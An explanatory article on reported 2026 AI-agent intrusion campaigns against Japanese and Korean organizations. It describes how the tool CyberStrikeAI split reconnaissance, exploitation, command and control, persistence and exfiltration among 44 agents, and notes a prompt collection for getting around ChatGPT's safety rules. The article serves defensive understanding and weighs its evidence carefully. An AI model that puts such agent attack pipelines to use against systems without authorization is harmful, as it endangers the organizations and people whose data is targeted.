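# CyberStrikeAI and its 44 AI agents in the 2026 attacks on Japanese organizations

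## The 2026 attacks on Japanese organizations and the terms needed to follow them

In October 2026 TrendAI, the enterprise security division of the Japanese company Trend Micro, described three server environments that attackers had used against organizations in Japan. In one of them, the open-source tool CyberStrikeAI divided the work among 44 AI agents, from finding targets to copying data out and writing reports. During a short period that month, the operator of that environment tested suspected weaknesses at 19 or more organizations, at least 16 of them in Japan, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). Such a test does not by itself mean that the attacker gained access. In the other two environments, people led the work and AI helped.

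### The stages of an intrusion

A hypothetical mail-order company sells kitchenware and has a website for its members. Five years ago it ran a prize draw on a small separate site, which nobody switched off. That site still runs on old software and is still connected to the members' database.

An attacker starts with reconnaissance, which means finding the company's internet addresses, its websites and the software behind them. This turns up the forgotten prize-draw site. The age of its software suggests a flaw for which the makers issued a fix years ago, but the company may have installed the fix, or a firewall may protect the site. So the attacker sends a request that will draw a telling response only if the flaw is there. Security researchers call this "validation activity", which means testing whether a suspected weakness in a target is real. The company has lost nothing so far, though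 its logs may hold a trace of the request.

In the next stage, exploitation, the attacker breaks in by using the flaw to make the server do something its owner never allowed. Command and control is the channel through which the attacker then sends orders to the compromised machine and receives the results. Persistence means preparing a way back in, such as a new account, so that a restart or a late repair does not shut the attacker out. The last stage is exfiltration, the copying of data out of the victim's systems. Here, the members' names and addresses leave over the same internet connection that carries the company's ordinary traffic.

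Real intrusions can skip or repeat stages. If a flaw lets an attacker read the database directly through the web page, the attacker may not need command and control or persistence, and can finish in one visit. In a large network, an intruder returns to reconnaissance repeatedly. The order of the stages still matters for understanding TrendAI's findings, because 19 organizations at the exfiltration stage would be much more serious than 19 at the validation stage.

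### Agents, frameworks and penetration testing

Software has done part of this work for decades. A scanner can check thousands of addresses overnight for one known flaw, but it cannot interpret an unfamiliar login page and choose what to try next, which until recently required a person.

An AI agent is a language model that has a goal and a set of tools and takes a series of actions without a person directing each one. A language model on its own only produces text, so a developer adds a program that reads the model's output, carries out the action it specifies, such as fetching a page or running a scan, and returns the result to the model as new input. The model then produces the next action, and the loop continues until the task ends or it reaches a limit.

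An agent framework is software that gives agents their roles and tools, passes work between them and stores the results. In the kitchenware example, one agent might do the reconnaissance and produce a list of websites. The framework would automatically pass the list to a second agent, which would pick out likely weaknesses for a third to validate. The operator is the person or group running the framework and its agents. An operator may only supply the targets or may intervene at every step, and much of the argument about "AI attacks" is about which of these the operator did.

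Penetration testing is an authorized attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. The tester goes through much the same stages as a criminal would, usually stops short of doing harm, and finishes with a report that sets out each weakness and the evidence for it. Permission separates the tester from the criminal, and the same tools work for both. CyberStrikeAI is an open-source penetration testing tool, so anyone can download and adapt it. ARTEX, a different tool that was already in the news when TrendAI published its findings, is also an open-source penetration testing tool. According to The Hacker News, TrendAI found a report for each organization tested, all in the same format and with an index of evidence. Criminals seldom write such reports, and CyberStrikeAI's origin in penetration testing probably explains them.

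### The leaks of autumn 2026

In September and October 2026, a series of Japanese companies announced that an intruder might have reached their customers' data. They included Book Off, a chain of second-hand shops, and the train company East Japan Railway (JR East). Yamaha Motor reported unauthorized access at a contractor that ran its online user community, which may have exposed the details of about 1,600 members. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks*, published on October 13, reported that a total of more than 68 million personal records had potentially been exposed in a little over two weeks.

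The 68 million records need not belong to 68 million of Japan's roughly 123 million inhabitants, since one person can buy from Book Off and also travel with JR East. "Potentially exposed" includes data that an intruder could have reached but may never have copied. The total also combines incidents of very different sizes, including one at Yamaha Motor that involved 1,600 members.

Martins (2026), in *A spate of cyber attacks has rocked Japan*, reported that by late October more than 100 attacks had affected major sectors that year and the ruling party was calling for an emergency taskforce to strengthen Japan's AI defenses.

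Public discussion of AI's role in the attacks conflated two explanations, one of which was about language. Foreign criminals used to find Japan a difficult target because they could not write convincing messages or negotiate ransoms in Japanese. News On Japan cited a senior researcher at a British defence and security institute who argued that machine translation had removed this obstacle and so changed the economics of attacking Japanese organizations. The argument works well for fraudulent emails and for ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, as the hacking group Qilin did to the brewer Asahi in September 2025. It explains less about leaks from neglected web systems, because an intruder does not need good Japanese to break into a vulnerable server.

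The other answer was that AI agents were doing the breaking in. Here the evidence came first from South Korea.

### ARTEX in South Korea and Japan

On October 7 the American security company CrowdStrike published *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). It had identified infrastructure behind a campaign against South Korean financial institutions in which the attacker stole data. ARTEX was a recently released penetration testing tool developed in China, and the campaign ran from late September to early October, as The Straits Times reported in *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026).

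The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) gives the fullest account of the findings. CrowdStrike found two servers. One, in Hong Kong, was the attacker's main base, and the other hosted ARTEX and had probably been used in the attacks on Korean financial institutions. The attacker had broken into one bank's loan inquiry service for brokers and another bank's mobile work-support system for employees. The attacker's main language model was DeepSeek v4.1-flash. The attacker also used Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3 in a supporting role in sessions of Claude Code, a coding tool from the AI company Anthropic.

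In one of those recorded sessions, the attacker asked for a security researcher's résumé that would describe the results of the hacking, and supplied an age of 26, an education and a location in Guangdong province. The attacker also asked about marketplaces for stolen Korean data. CrowdStrike concluded with "moderate confidence" that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who was probably after money. It thought the personal details likely belonged to the attacker but cautioned that they were not enough to establish the attacker's identity, according to The Straits Times.

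Hana Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Shinhan Bank all suffered breaches in the same period, and on October 6 President Lee Jae Myung said there were signs that AI played a part in some of the incidents. The Korea Times noted that the full extent of the intrusions and the amount of stolen data remained unconfirmed. Investigators were still examining what had happened at each bank.

On October 19, GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae, a Japanese security testing and incident response company, reported that it had found ARTEX on the infrastructure from which the attacks came. It announced this in *相次ぐ不正アクセスの攻撃元の多くがAIであることを確認* (2026), roughly "AI confirmed as the source of many of the recent intrusions". In an earlier post, before it had examined that infrastructure, the company had only inferred that AI was probably involved from forensic logs, the traces left on victims' machines.

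This one infrastructure had about 20 Japanese companies as its targets, nine of them with sites in the same line of business. As far as GMO could observe, it attacked almost nobody outside Japan. Setting this beside CrowdStrike's findings, the company concluded that the attackers were running campaigns against one country and one industry at a time and preparing a separate machine for each. With that pattern in mind it searched further and found six more infrastructures that used AI and went mostly after Japanese companies. Their main targets were:

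- digital gifts and retail distribution
- education, gifts and printing
- point-based gifts and marketing
- insurance and finance
- e-commerce, media and logistics
- e-commerce alone

Gifts appear in three of the six, perhaps because gift codes and loyalty points are easy to turn into money.

Eight of the Japanese companies that GMO identified as targets had already announced leaks in September or October. GMO took this as a sign that one group was behind several of the season's breaches, and it passed its information to law enforcement. The overlap supports that view, since eight companies on these attackers' lists are unlikely to have all lost data to someone else within the same few weeks, but it isn't proof. GMO did not name the companies or tie any leak to a particular system, as EconoTimes' *GMO Says ARTEX Was Used in Attacks on Japanese Companies* (2026) pointed out, and CrowdStrike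 had not established that the Korean and Japanese attacks had the same operator. GMO's post also does not say what AI did on the other six machines. It calls them AI-using infrastructures but confirms ARTEX by name only on the first machine.

GMO could count only victims that were among the targets it had found and had also publicly disclosed a leak. Its count of eight is therefore best read as a minimum for the leaks that may trace back to attackers with AI tools, and the real share is unknown.

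More than one kind of attacker used ARTEX. On October 29, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reported that an espionage group the company tracks had used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial language model against several high-value targets. Because anyone can download ARTEX, finding it in an attack does little to identify the attacker. Similar tools were also spreading. By mid-November, a Japan-led investigation had counted about 1,000 suspected attack servers, most of them hosting AI tools like ARTEX, according to The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026).

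### The TrendAI report and its material

TrendAI published four days after GMO. Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* (2026), "Not only ARTEX", is dated October 23 and carries the names of Joseph C Chen, a staff researcher at TrendAI, and Bakuei Matsukawa, a principal threat researcher there. TECH+ gives the same publication date in *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026). Trend Micro's English version, *Not Only ARTEX: The Different Levels AI is Used in Attacks Targeting Japan*, was online by October 27, when The Hacker News linked to it.

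Chen and Matsukawa were responding to a public debate that had come to focus on one tool. They cited findings from GMO and CrowdStrike, and a joint review by Macnica's security research centre, ITOCHU Cyber & Intelligence and Secure Sky Technology of the surge in Japanese web intrusions. They had themselves seen attackers using AI against Japan, but they objected to treating all such attacks as the same. They had analyzed three cases. In Case A, which they call AI-driven, an automated platform covered the whole process. In Case B (AI-assisted), humans led the operation and AI helped with planning and toolmaking. In Case C (limited AI assistance), AI had left traces only in the making of the tools. They also held that attackers were still getting in the same ways, through configuration mistakes and outdated systems open to the internet, much like the kitchenware company's forgotten prize draw.

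Trend Micro worked from what it calls attack infrastructure, the whole server environment from which an attacker runs a series of attacks. It reports that the three environments held tools and scripts for reconnaissance and attack, target lists, attack results and records, and the operators' command histories. This evidence is unusually good because it lets an investigator see which software was on the attacker's machine and how the operator had set it up. An investigator with only the victim's logs sees incoming requests, and a burst of fast, regular requests could have come from an AI agent or an ordinary script. GMO had only such logs before October 19.

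This material doesn't show the victim's side. A name on a target list shows only that the operator was interested in an organization, and a log entry shows only an attempt. Even a file marked as a success records only what the tool registered, which can be wrong. Establishing a breach takes either stolen data on the server or confirmation from the victim. The sample may also be unrepresentative. The Hacker News describes the three environments as exposed, and operators who leave their working files within reach of outsiders may be more careless than most. If so, more careful operators are missing from the sample, and three servers can't show whether they use AI more or less than these operators did.

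## What CyberStrikeAI is and where it was used before Japan

CyberStrikeAI was less than a year old when TrendAI described its use against Japanese organizations. A developer using the name Ed1s0nZ first posted it on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, on November 8, 2025, according to Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*. Team Cymru, a security company that monitors internet traffic, became interested in the tool after finding it on a server used to attack firewalls around the world in early 2026.

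### How the tool works

CyberStrikeAI connects a language model to more than 100 existing security programs, such as scanners that look for open connections or known flaws. It has no model of its own, so the operator connects it to a commercial one such as GPT, Claude or DeepSeek, according to SourcePulse's February 2026 catalog entry, *CyberStrikeAI by Ed1s0nZ*.

The operator types a goal in ordinary language. The model receives the goal and a list of available programs, each defined for the platform by a short file called a "recipe". The model then picks a program at each turn of the usual agent loop. A single scan can produce far more text than a model can usefully take in at once, so the platform splits long results into pages, compresses them and keeps them in a searchable archive. If a program is missing, the platform tries a substitute, which can leave gaps in the test.

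In the kitchenware company's case, the first scan would find the forgotten prize-draw site and the age of its software, and the model would then choose a second program to check for the known flaw. Both programs could have existed for years. CyberStrikeAI uses the model to read the first program's output and work out what to give the second, which a person previously had to do.

CyberStrikeAI also guides the model with roles and skills. A role, such as web application tester, limits the programs the model can choose from. A skill is a set of instructions for one kind of test, which an agent calls up when needed. The platform draws the whole attack as a chain of steps with risk scores, which the operator can replay one at a time.

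The model is interchangeable, so if one provider closes an operator's account, the operator can switch to another provider's model. This also means that finding CyberStrikeAI on a server does not show which model was directing it.

### Why it serves both testers and criminals

CyberStrikeAI works equally well for a tester and a thief, who differ in whether they have permission and how they use the results. A tester hired by the kitchenware company normally has a contract that gives permission and sets the scope. It might allow tests of the prize-draw site during one week in March and exclude the servers of the firm that handles card payments. A thief attacks any system the flaws expose. The tester copies just enough data to prove that a flaw exists and gives the report to the company, which repairs the site. A thief keeps the data and can use the same report to break in again.

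The project's GitHub page told users to run the tool only on systems "you own or are explicitly authorized to test", according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). By July 2026 the tool also had audit logs and approval steps, which let a person check an action before an agent takes it, according to *CyberStrikeAI*, a catalog page from the software agency DEV.co. These controls help a tester keep the agents within the agreed limits of a test, but they can't establish that the test was authorized, and a criminal can approve each step just as a tester can.

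### The campaign against FortiGate devices

FortiGate is a line of firewalls from the American company Fortinet. These are edge devices, which sit between an organization's internal network and the internet, and many also let employees log in from outside. Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, an attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGates in more than 55 countries. The first-hand account is *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), which Amazon's threat intelligence team published on the blog of AWS, the company's cloud business.

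There were probably fewer than 600 victims, because Amazon saw clusters of devices that each appeared to belong to one large organization or service provider. It found concentrations of devices in South Asia, Southeast Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean, West Africa and Northern Europe. This list was incomplete and did not include East Asia.

The attacker scanned automatically for the management pages that administrators use to configure FortiGate firewalls, then tried commonly reused passwords. These pages should be reachable only from inside the organization or from a few known addresses, but on the compromised devices they were open to the whole internet and required only a password. Amazon saw no sign that the attacker exploited any vulnerability in FortiGate. Taking the pages off the internet would have closed this route, while installing Fortinet's latest updates would not. A second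 login factor would have made a guessed password far less useful.

Once logged in, the attacker downloaded the firewall's configuration, which can contain recoverable passwords for remote access and a map of the network. The attacker could then use these to enter the internal network the way an employee logs in from home. At several organizations, the attacker compromised Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing user accounts, and copied complete databases of credentials. The attacker also targeted backup servers. Criminals often do this before deploying ransomware, but Amazon did not report any ransomware being deployed afterward.

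Amazon judged the attacker to be a Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably motivated by money, with low to medium skill and no known state backing. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write scripts and attack plans, which included time estimates and expected success rates. According to The Hacker News (2026), these services included Claude and DeepSeek. Once, the attacker gave a model the full layout of a victim's internal network, along with working passwords, and asked how to reach more machines.

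The plans were technically accurate, but the attacker struggled whenever a network differed from what the plan assumed. Attempts to exploit known flaws in other software mostly failed because the victim had installed the fix, had closed the connection or was running a version without the flaw. The attacker's notes on one victim described its main systems as "well-protected". When defences held, the attacker moved on to an easier target. AI made it possible to attack many organizations at once, but it helped little against well-maintained networks.

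Amazon could see this much because the attacker had left attack plans, source code and victims' data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. The operators whose servers TrendAI later examined were similarly careless.

### What Team Cymru added

Amazon's account does not mention CyberStrikeAI, but it lists two internet addresses that the attacker used, one of them for scanning and exploitation. Team Cymru looked up that address in its own scan data and found a CyberStrikeAI banner, the short text with which a program identifies itself to anyone who connects. Team Cymru's traffic records also showed the address communicating with FortiGate devices.

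This establishes that the tool was on the attacker's server, but not what it did there. Traffic records like these show which machines exchanged data, and the attacker had other scanning software that could have produced the same connections. The Hacker News went beyond this evidence in March when it wrote that the attacker had used CyberStrikeAI to carry out the attacks. That may be true, but Amazon mostly describes a person asking models for plans and scripts and then running them. The tool may also have been there for only part of the campaign, since Team Cymru last saw it at that address on January 30, while Amazon recorded the attacker using the address until February 18.

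Team Cymru then searched for the same banner elsewhere and found 21 addresses running CyberStrikeAI between January 20 and February 26. It located nine in China, six in Singapore, three in the United States and one each in Hong Kong, Japan and Switzerland. The Swiss address is the one from the FortiGate campaign, and Team Cymru did not link the other 20 to that campaign. Servers can be rented anywhere, so the address in Japan is not evidence of targets there.

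Team Cymru interpreted the 21 addresses as a sharp rise in operational use and expected Chinese-speaking attackers in particular to adopt the tool. It had seen few such servers around the tool's release in November, so the tool had spread by February. But the banner looks the same whether a criminal, a student or a hired tester runs the server, and only one of the 21 addresses is known to have belonged to an attacker. AWS similarly noted that penetration testers widely use the other open-source tools in the campaign, so the presence of those tools alone does not prove an intrusion.

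### The developer and the alleged links to the Chinese state

Ed1s0nZ's real name is not public. Team Cymru, citing activity that was visible on GitHub, places the developer in China and assesses that the person has "some ties to the Chinese government".

On December 19, 2025, Ed1s0nZ submitted CyberStrikeAI to the Starlink Project, a showcase for open-source security tools run by 404, the research lab of the Chinese security company Knownsec. Internal Knownsec documents had leaked shortly before. DomainTools' *THE KNOWNSEC LEAK* uses them to argue that the company, which presents itself as a network defender, is also an offensive cyber contractor for China's security services and military.

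On January 5, 2026, the developer, Ed1s0nZ, added a line to their profile about an award for contributions in 2024 from the China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security (CNNVD). China's Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, oversees the database. Citing research by the security company Bitsight, Team Cymru says the database's reward program arguably exists to collect unknown flaws before they are publicly disclosed. Ed1s0nZ later deleted the line.

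Team Cymru also pointed to the developer's other projects, two of which look for ways to gain higher privileges on a system. The Hacker News reported that the projects also included a ransomware program and a collection of prompts for getting around ChatGPT's safety rules. Ed1s0nZ described all the shared work as "purely for research and learning".

The evidence shows contact with organizations that have state ties, and the award suggests that Ed1s0nZ reported at least one flaw to a state database, but neither shows that the state employed the developer or ordered the tool. Submitting a new project to a well-known showcase is an ordinary way to find users, and DomainTools' case concerns Knownsec, not the people who submit tools to it. The deleted line is the most suggestive detail. Team Cymru first called the deletion "potentially" an attempt to cover up ties, then in its report's outlook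 took it to indicate an active effort to do so. But a developer whose tool was attracting foreign attention might have removed the line for less sinister reasons.

As with ARTEX, the tool's origin is weak evidence of who uses it. The only attacker Team Cymru connected to CyberStrikeAI spoke Russian and probably wanted money.

### What changed by October 2026

SourcePulse's entry from late February describes a single AI decision engine that directed the other programs, and it lists no command and control features. By early July, DEV.co's page listed several ways to run multiple agents together, including one in which a supervising agent assigns the work, and a shared "blackboard" for storing facts about a project. The tool could also analyze screenshots. For the later stages of an intrusion, it now had built-in command and control and a manager for web shells, small programs that give an intruder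 continued access to a web server.

Both pages are catalog summaries, so the features missing from the February one may already have existed. But the description that Team Cymru copied from the project at about the same time doesn't mention them either, so Ed1s0nZ most likely added them, or at least made them prominent, between March and July. The Hacker News reported that Case A's operator used many agents and automated command and control in October. The operator would not have needed to build either capability from scratch.

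Interest in the project grew over the same months, from 835 GitHub stars (similar to bookmarks) in late February to about 5,000 in early July. In late September the Chinese security company ThreatBook bought it. ThreatBook said that more than 2,300 networks were running the tool and that the company would keep the open-source version available alongside a new enterprise edition (Veloso, 2026, *ThreatBook acquires CyberStrikeAI in red team push*).

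That plan lasted less than two months. On November 26 ThreatBook withdrew the open-source version from GitHub because attackers worldwide were using such tools at growing speed and scale. Earlier that month the security company Kaspersky had reported another case, in which attackers who had broken into educational organizations in Africa and Latin America used CyberStrikeAI to gain control of the wider network. ThreatBook now offers only a closed edition, to enterprises whose identity it has verified, whereas the open-source version had relied on a warning. ThreatBook also now has a paid product with no free version competing with it.

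David Shipley of Beauceron Security, quoted by longform.social, had called it "irresponsible" to release such a capable tool as open source, and thought it differed from earlier tools that ethical hackers could use responsibly. The FortiGate campaign only partly supports his argument, because the attacker got much of the necessary help from commercial AI services and would still have had that help without CyberStrikeAI. His objection is stronger against the July version, which spared attackers the work of coordinating several agents and setting up command and control.

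Withdrawing CyberStrikeAI could not remove the copies already in circulation. The project had more than 1,300 forks, which are separate copies that other users can develop on their own. Its license in July allowed anyone to modify and redistribute the code. Four days after ThreatBook's announcement, The Hacker News found that independent copies were still online.

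## How the 44 agents divided the work of an attack

Case A is the only one of TrendAI's three cases in which a platform automated the whole attack process. Trend Micro calls that platform an agent "harness", meaning the software around a language model that lets it act, which is roughly the same as an agent framework. According to The Hacker News, the process began with reconnaissance, followed by finding and validating weaknesses, exploitation, command and control, persistence, exfiltration and reporting.

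This list covers what the operator had equipped the platform to do, and it doesn't show that any organization went through every stage. The Hacker News gives the stages and the number of agents but not each agent's role. The stage itself largely determines what an agent has to do, though, and the kitchenware company can again serve as the example target.

### From finding targets to testing weaknesses

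Reconnaissance is mostly collecting and sorting information. A person would run several scanners against the kitchenware company, combine the results into one list, remove the duplicates and work out which addresses belong to the company. The prize-draw site is easy to miss if it has its own domain name, but an agent can recognize it from the company's name at the foot of the page. The agent then passes on a list of the company's sites and the software each one runs.

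The next step is to compare that inventory with known flaws, which produces a list of suspected weaknesses, many of them wrong. For example, the prize-draw server may report an old version number even though its hosting firm has repaired the flaw, because repairs do not always change the number. Validation removes such mistakes. A scanner can recognize the expected response to a test request, but a person used to have to interpret unexpected responses and think of another check when the first was inconclusive. A language model can now do some of that work. The agent passes on the confirmed weaknesses with evidence, such as a saved copy of the server's response.

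Legitimate testers divide the work in a similar way. The security company Rapid7 built a multi-agent system for its red team, the staff who carry out authorized attacks, because much of a penetration test is structured and repetitive, such as mapping everything a client has exposed, tracing how data moves through source code and writing up findings in a consistent format. Rapid7 kept people in charge of decisions such as what to test next and whether a flaw is exploitable, which require judgment it considers "deeply human".

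The platform in Case A at least partly automated work that Rapid7 left to people. This may be because criminals need less judgment than Rapid7's testers, who have to understand what a flaw would mean for the client's business and who fail the client if they overlook a serious one. A criminal can give up on a difficult target and move on to the next.

### From breaking in to copying data out

Exploitation turns a confirmed weakness into access. A person would have to choose a method, adapt it to the exact software on the server and find out why the first attempt failed. The attacker in the FortiGate campaign often got stuck at this point. In an agent framework, the agent receives the error message and can try a variation without waiting for the operator. This helps when the first attempt was slightly wrong, but not when the company has patched the weakness. If an attempt succeeds, the agent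 has a foothold, or some degree of control over the server, which it passes on with a record of how it got there.

TrendAI's researchers mentioned command and control when they described platforms that automated the entire workflow. An intruder working by hand has to send orders to each compromised machine and read the replies, which limits how many machines one person can handle. A framework that automates this stage can keep a register of the machines while agents send the orders and read the replies. The later agents need the command-and-control connection to reach the victim's systems.

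TECH+ describes the persistence stage in Case A as maintaining the state of intrusion. An agent that prepares a way back into the prize-draw server has to record it in the framework's shared storage so that agents that start later can use it, whereas a human intruder would remember it. A person would also consider which method the company's administrators are least likely to notice, and that depends on how they run their servers.

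Exfiltration involves deciding which data is worth taking. The members' database behind the prize-draw site may hold hundreds of tables, most of them about stock levels and page views. A language model can read the Japanese labels directly to find the names and addresses, while an intruder who can't read Japanese would have to translate them first. An agent can then copy the relevant tables and pass on a list of their contents.

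The last stage, reporting, would take a person hours for each organization. In Case A, the platform produced every report in the same format and added an index of evidence. Such an index typically links each finding to the file that supports it, so the operator can check the server's response instead of relying on an agent's summary. The uniform format also lets the operator compare many organizations quickly and choose where to return. TrendAI took the uniformity as a sign that the platform, rather than an operator, had written the reports.

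### Why a framework uses many agents

A single agent with all the tools could in principle carry out a whole attack. Developers split the work among several agents largely because a language model has a limited working memory, called its context window, which has to hold the instructions, the tool results and the model's earlier steps. Models tend to become less reliable as the window fills, and the scans of the kitchenware company could fill much of it before exploitation began.

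Each specialized agent in CyberStrikeAI starts with a nearly empty memory and a short brief. Its role limits its tools and changes the model's standing instructions, according to *Exploring CyberStrikeAI*, besthub.dev's introduction to the tool for developers. An agent with only reconnaissance tools can't move on to exploitation, and with fewer programs to choose from, it is less likely to pick the wrong one.

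Separate agents can work at the same time. While one examines the prize-draw site, another can examine the members' site, and a third can start on a different company. This is probably the main benefit for an attacker who targets many organizations. TrendAI's researchers said of such attacks that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors", but that attackers can now try thousands of doors at once.

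One agent can also check another's results. This is useful because an agent that has spent twenty steps pursuing a flaw may read an ambiguous response as a success, and an agent that sees only the response isn't influenced by those steps. The check is weaker than a second person's opinion because both agents may run on the same model and make the same mistake.

Dividing the work among agents also makes coordination harder. If each of the 44 agents could message every other, there would be 946 possible pairs (44 × 43 ÷ 2), and the agents would spend much of their time reading messages irrelevant to their own tasks. If one agent acts as coordinator and the others communicate only with it, there are 43 pairs. besthub.dev lists this kind of arrangement as one of three that CyberStrikeAI offers. The Hacker News does not report which one the operator in Case A used.

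A coordinator takes time to read the results and write new briefs, and the extra model use costs money. It can also leave out a detail that a later agent needs. If it misunderstands the operator's goal, it will misdirect every other agent.

One agent's mistake also affects the work of later agents. If the reconnaissance agent wrongly lists another firm's server as belonging to the kitchenware company, later agents will test and perhaps attack that server, and the final report will attribute evidence from it to the kitchenware company.

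Even a low error rate adds up over several handovers. If each of seven stages passed on a correct result 95 percent of the time, and errors at one stage had no connection with errors at another, the chance that all seven were correct would be

0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70

or about 70 percent. With 90 percent at each stage, it would be only 48 percent. These rates are made up for illustration and do not come from Case A. In practice the chance could be better, because a second check can catch a mistake before the next agent acts on it, or worse, because one early mistake can lead to others.

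An attacker can tolerate a high failure rate, however, because a false finding wastes only some computing time. A hired tester who reports false findings loses the client's trust. A chain that failed half the time would therefore be a poor product for a security company, but it could still suit an attacker with many targets.

### What the number 44 measures

The number of agents reflects how the operator, or whoever configured the platform, divided the work. An agent in such a framework is essentially a set of instructions and permitted tools attached to a model. All 44 may use the same model, so they are not equivalent to a team of 44 hackers.

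The Hacker News reports that the platform delegated the work among 44 agents, but not how many ran at once. Most may have been idle at any given moment. More than 44 could also have run at once if the framework started several copies of the same agent for different targets.

CyberStrikeAI comes with 12 preset roles, according to besthub.dev, and a user can add another by writing a short file. The operator in Case A may have added roles, but several agents could also have shared one, or a later version of the tool could have included more. Extra agents take little work to create. If an operator replaced one reconnaissance agent with three, for websites, mail servers and remote-access equipment, the total would rise from 44 to 46, but the platform might be no more capable.

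Forty-four is not an especially large number of agents either. Companies were already using systems with hundreds of specialized agents by February 2026, according to *AI Agents and How They Are Used in Pentesting* (2026), a post from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit.

The number of agents is also a poor measure of skill. An attack's results depend on the model, the tools, the operator's choices and how well the target maintains its systems. Forty-four agents on a weak model may just repeat the same failed attempt in more places. An elaborate platform also does not require an expert operator, especially when much of it is free to download. Geller (2026) reported on October 22, in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*, that CrowdStrike expects low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous within a year. If CrowdStrike is right, investigators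 will be less and less able to infer an attacker's ability from the sophistication of the tools.

Case A had 44 agents, and its best-documented result is a set of tests at 19 organizations. By comparison, the attacker in the FortiGate campaign broke into more than 600 devices, and Amazon's account of that campaign mentions no team of specialized agents.

### What happened to the 19 organizations

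TrendAI identified 19 organizations that the platform tested, at least 16 of them in Japan. The real number of targets may be higher, because a server's address does not always show who uses it. Many small companies, for example, share a hosting provider's machines.

Trend Micro published its findings on October 23, 2026, and the tests took place earlier that month, so the tests took about three weeks at most, an average of nearly one organization a day. One person with an ordinary scanner could check 19 websites for a known flaw in an afternoon, but would need much longer to investigate the unclear results and write 19 reports with indexed evidence. The platform would have saved the most work on those investigations and reports.

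The 19 organizations were not necessarily breached. Validation might have found no flaw, or the operator might have found one and never used it.

The Hacker News does not report a confirmed breach or stolen data in Case A. It does report that the intruder in Case B stole land and commercial records, Windows credentials and email. The omission for Case A therefore more likely means that TrendAI had no confirmed theft to report there than that an editor cut the details.

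This does not establish that all 19 organizations were safe. The platform could break in, maintain access and copy data out, and the operator presumably meant to use those capabilities. Eight of the targets that GMO identified had announced leaks, but The Hacker News does not report whether any of the 19 had. On the available evidence, the operator used the platform to test at least 16 Japanese organizations. Headlines about agents that automate everything "from reconnaissance to data theft" describe the platform accurately, but readers could easily take them to mean that the agents stole data from the organizations they tested.

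### Japanese forms and fake login pages

The platform could also generate forms and fake login pages in Japanese. A fake login page imitates a real one to trick customers or employees into sending the attacker their passwords. A stolen password would give the operator another way in when validation found no flaw. Even if the kitchenware company had switched off the prize-draw site, an employee's password might still have opened its email or remote-access system.

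Both TECH+ and The Hacker News report that the platform could produce the pages, but neither reports that the operator used one. A fake page also works only if people visit it, which usually takes a convincing email or text message, and The Hacker News mentions no such messages in Case A.

Attackers can copy the text of an existing login page, so language skills matter more when they have no original to imitate. After a leak, for example, a criminal might invent a page that asks worried customers to confirm their details. Japanese forms commonly ask for a name twice, once in the usual characters and once in a phonetic script that shows how to pronounce it. A form without the second field could look odd to a Japanese customer even if every word on it was correct. The instructions also need the right level of politeness. A language model trained on many such forms can follow these conventions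 even if the operator doesn't know them.

This somewhat supports the argument that AI has removed the language barrier that once protected Japan. An operator with this platform would not have needed a Japanese speaker to write the pages. But the feature does not show that the operator did not know Japanese, since a fluent speaker could also use it to save time. The tests at the 16 Japanese organizations did not depend on such pages.

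Reading Japanese may have been at least as useful to the operator as writing it. A model can work out from a Japanese web page which company owns a server, what an error message means and which files contain customer records. The victim would see none of this, whereas customers or employees can notice and report a fake page, although they can no longer count on clumsy Japanese to give it away.

### Targets outside Japan and the unknown models

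The operator in Case A also targeted organizations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The Hacker News does not report how many, or whether they were among the 19. If the platform tested exactly 19 organizations, at most three were outside Japan.

These targets suggest that the operator in Case A concentrated on Japan, but slightly less strictly than in the case of the ARTEX infrastructure that GMO examined, which was used to attack almost nobody outside Japan. The platform could presumably produce forms and login pages in Chinese as easily as in Japanese, because the language model writes them, although The Hacker News mentions only Japanese ones.

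The AI models used by the agents are unknown, unlike those behind the FortiGate campaign and the ARTEX attacks in South Korea. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the operator needed one of the strongest models or whether a cheap one was enough. The answer would affect how many other people could run a similar platform, and at what cost.

Whether the agents used a commercial service or an open model would also affect who could stop them. A commercial provider may have records of their requests and can close the account, but there is no account to close if the operator downloaded an open model and ran it on a private server.

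## The two other attack infrastructures and how the three compare

The operators in Cases B and C led their attacks themselves and used AI mainly to prepare them. Of the three cases, The Hacker News reports stolen data only in Case B, where the intruder got in with a default password.

### Case B: land records and a search for AI capacity

Case B was a 24-day campaign in August and September 2026. People led it and used a language model to speed up their planning and tool development.

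One intrusion was into a geographic information system (GIS), which stores records by location and displays them on a map. Cities use such systems to track water pipes, for example, and property companies use them for land. This one was open to the internet and still accepted its default credentials, the username and password the product ships with. Makers often print these in the manual, so an intruder only has to recognize the product and look them up.

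The intruder took cadastral records, which describe plots of land and usually name their owners, as well as commercial records, Windows credentials and email data. A GIS server could easily hold the land and commercial records. Email and Windows credentials are normally stored on other machines, so the intruder may have used the server to get into the rest of the network. If so, changing the GIS password afterwards would not have been enough, because the stolen Windows credentials would still have worked.

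The operator also targeted AI workflow platforms and inference services, apparently to get large amounts of inference capacity at low cost. Inference means running a trained model to get answers from it, and an inference service does this on request for other programs. A workflow platform connects a model to a company's other software. The kitchenware company, for example, could use one to sort customers' complaints and draft replies.

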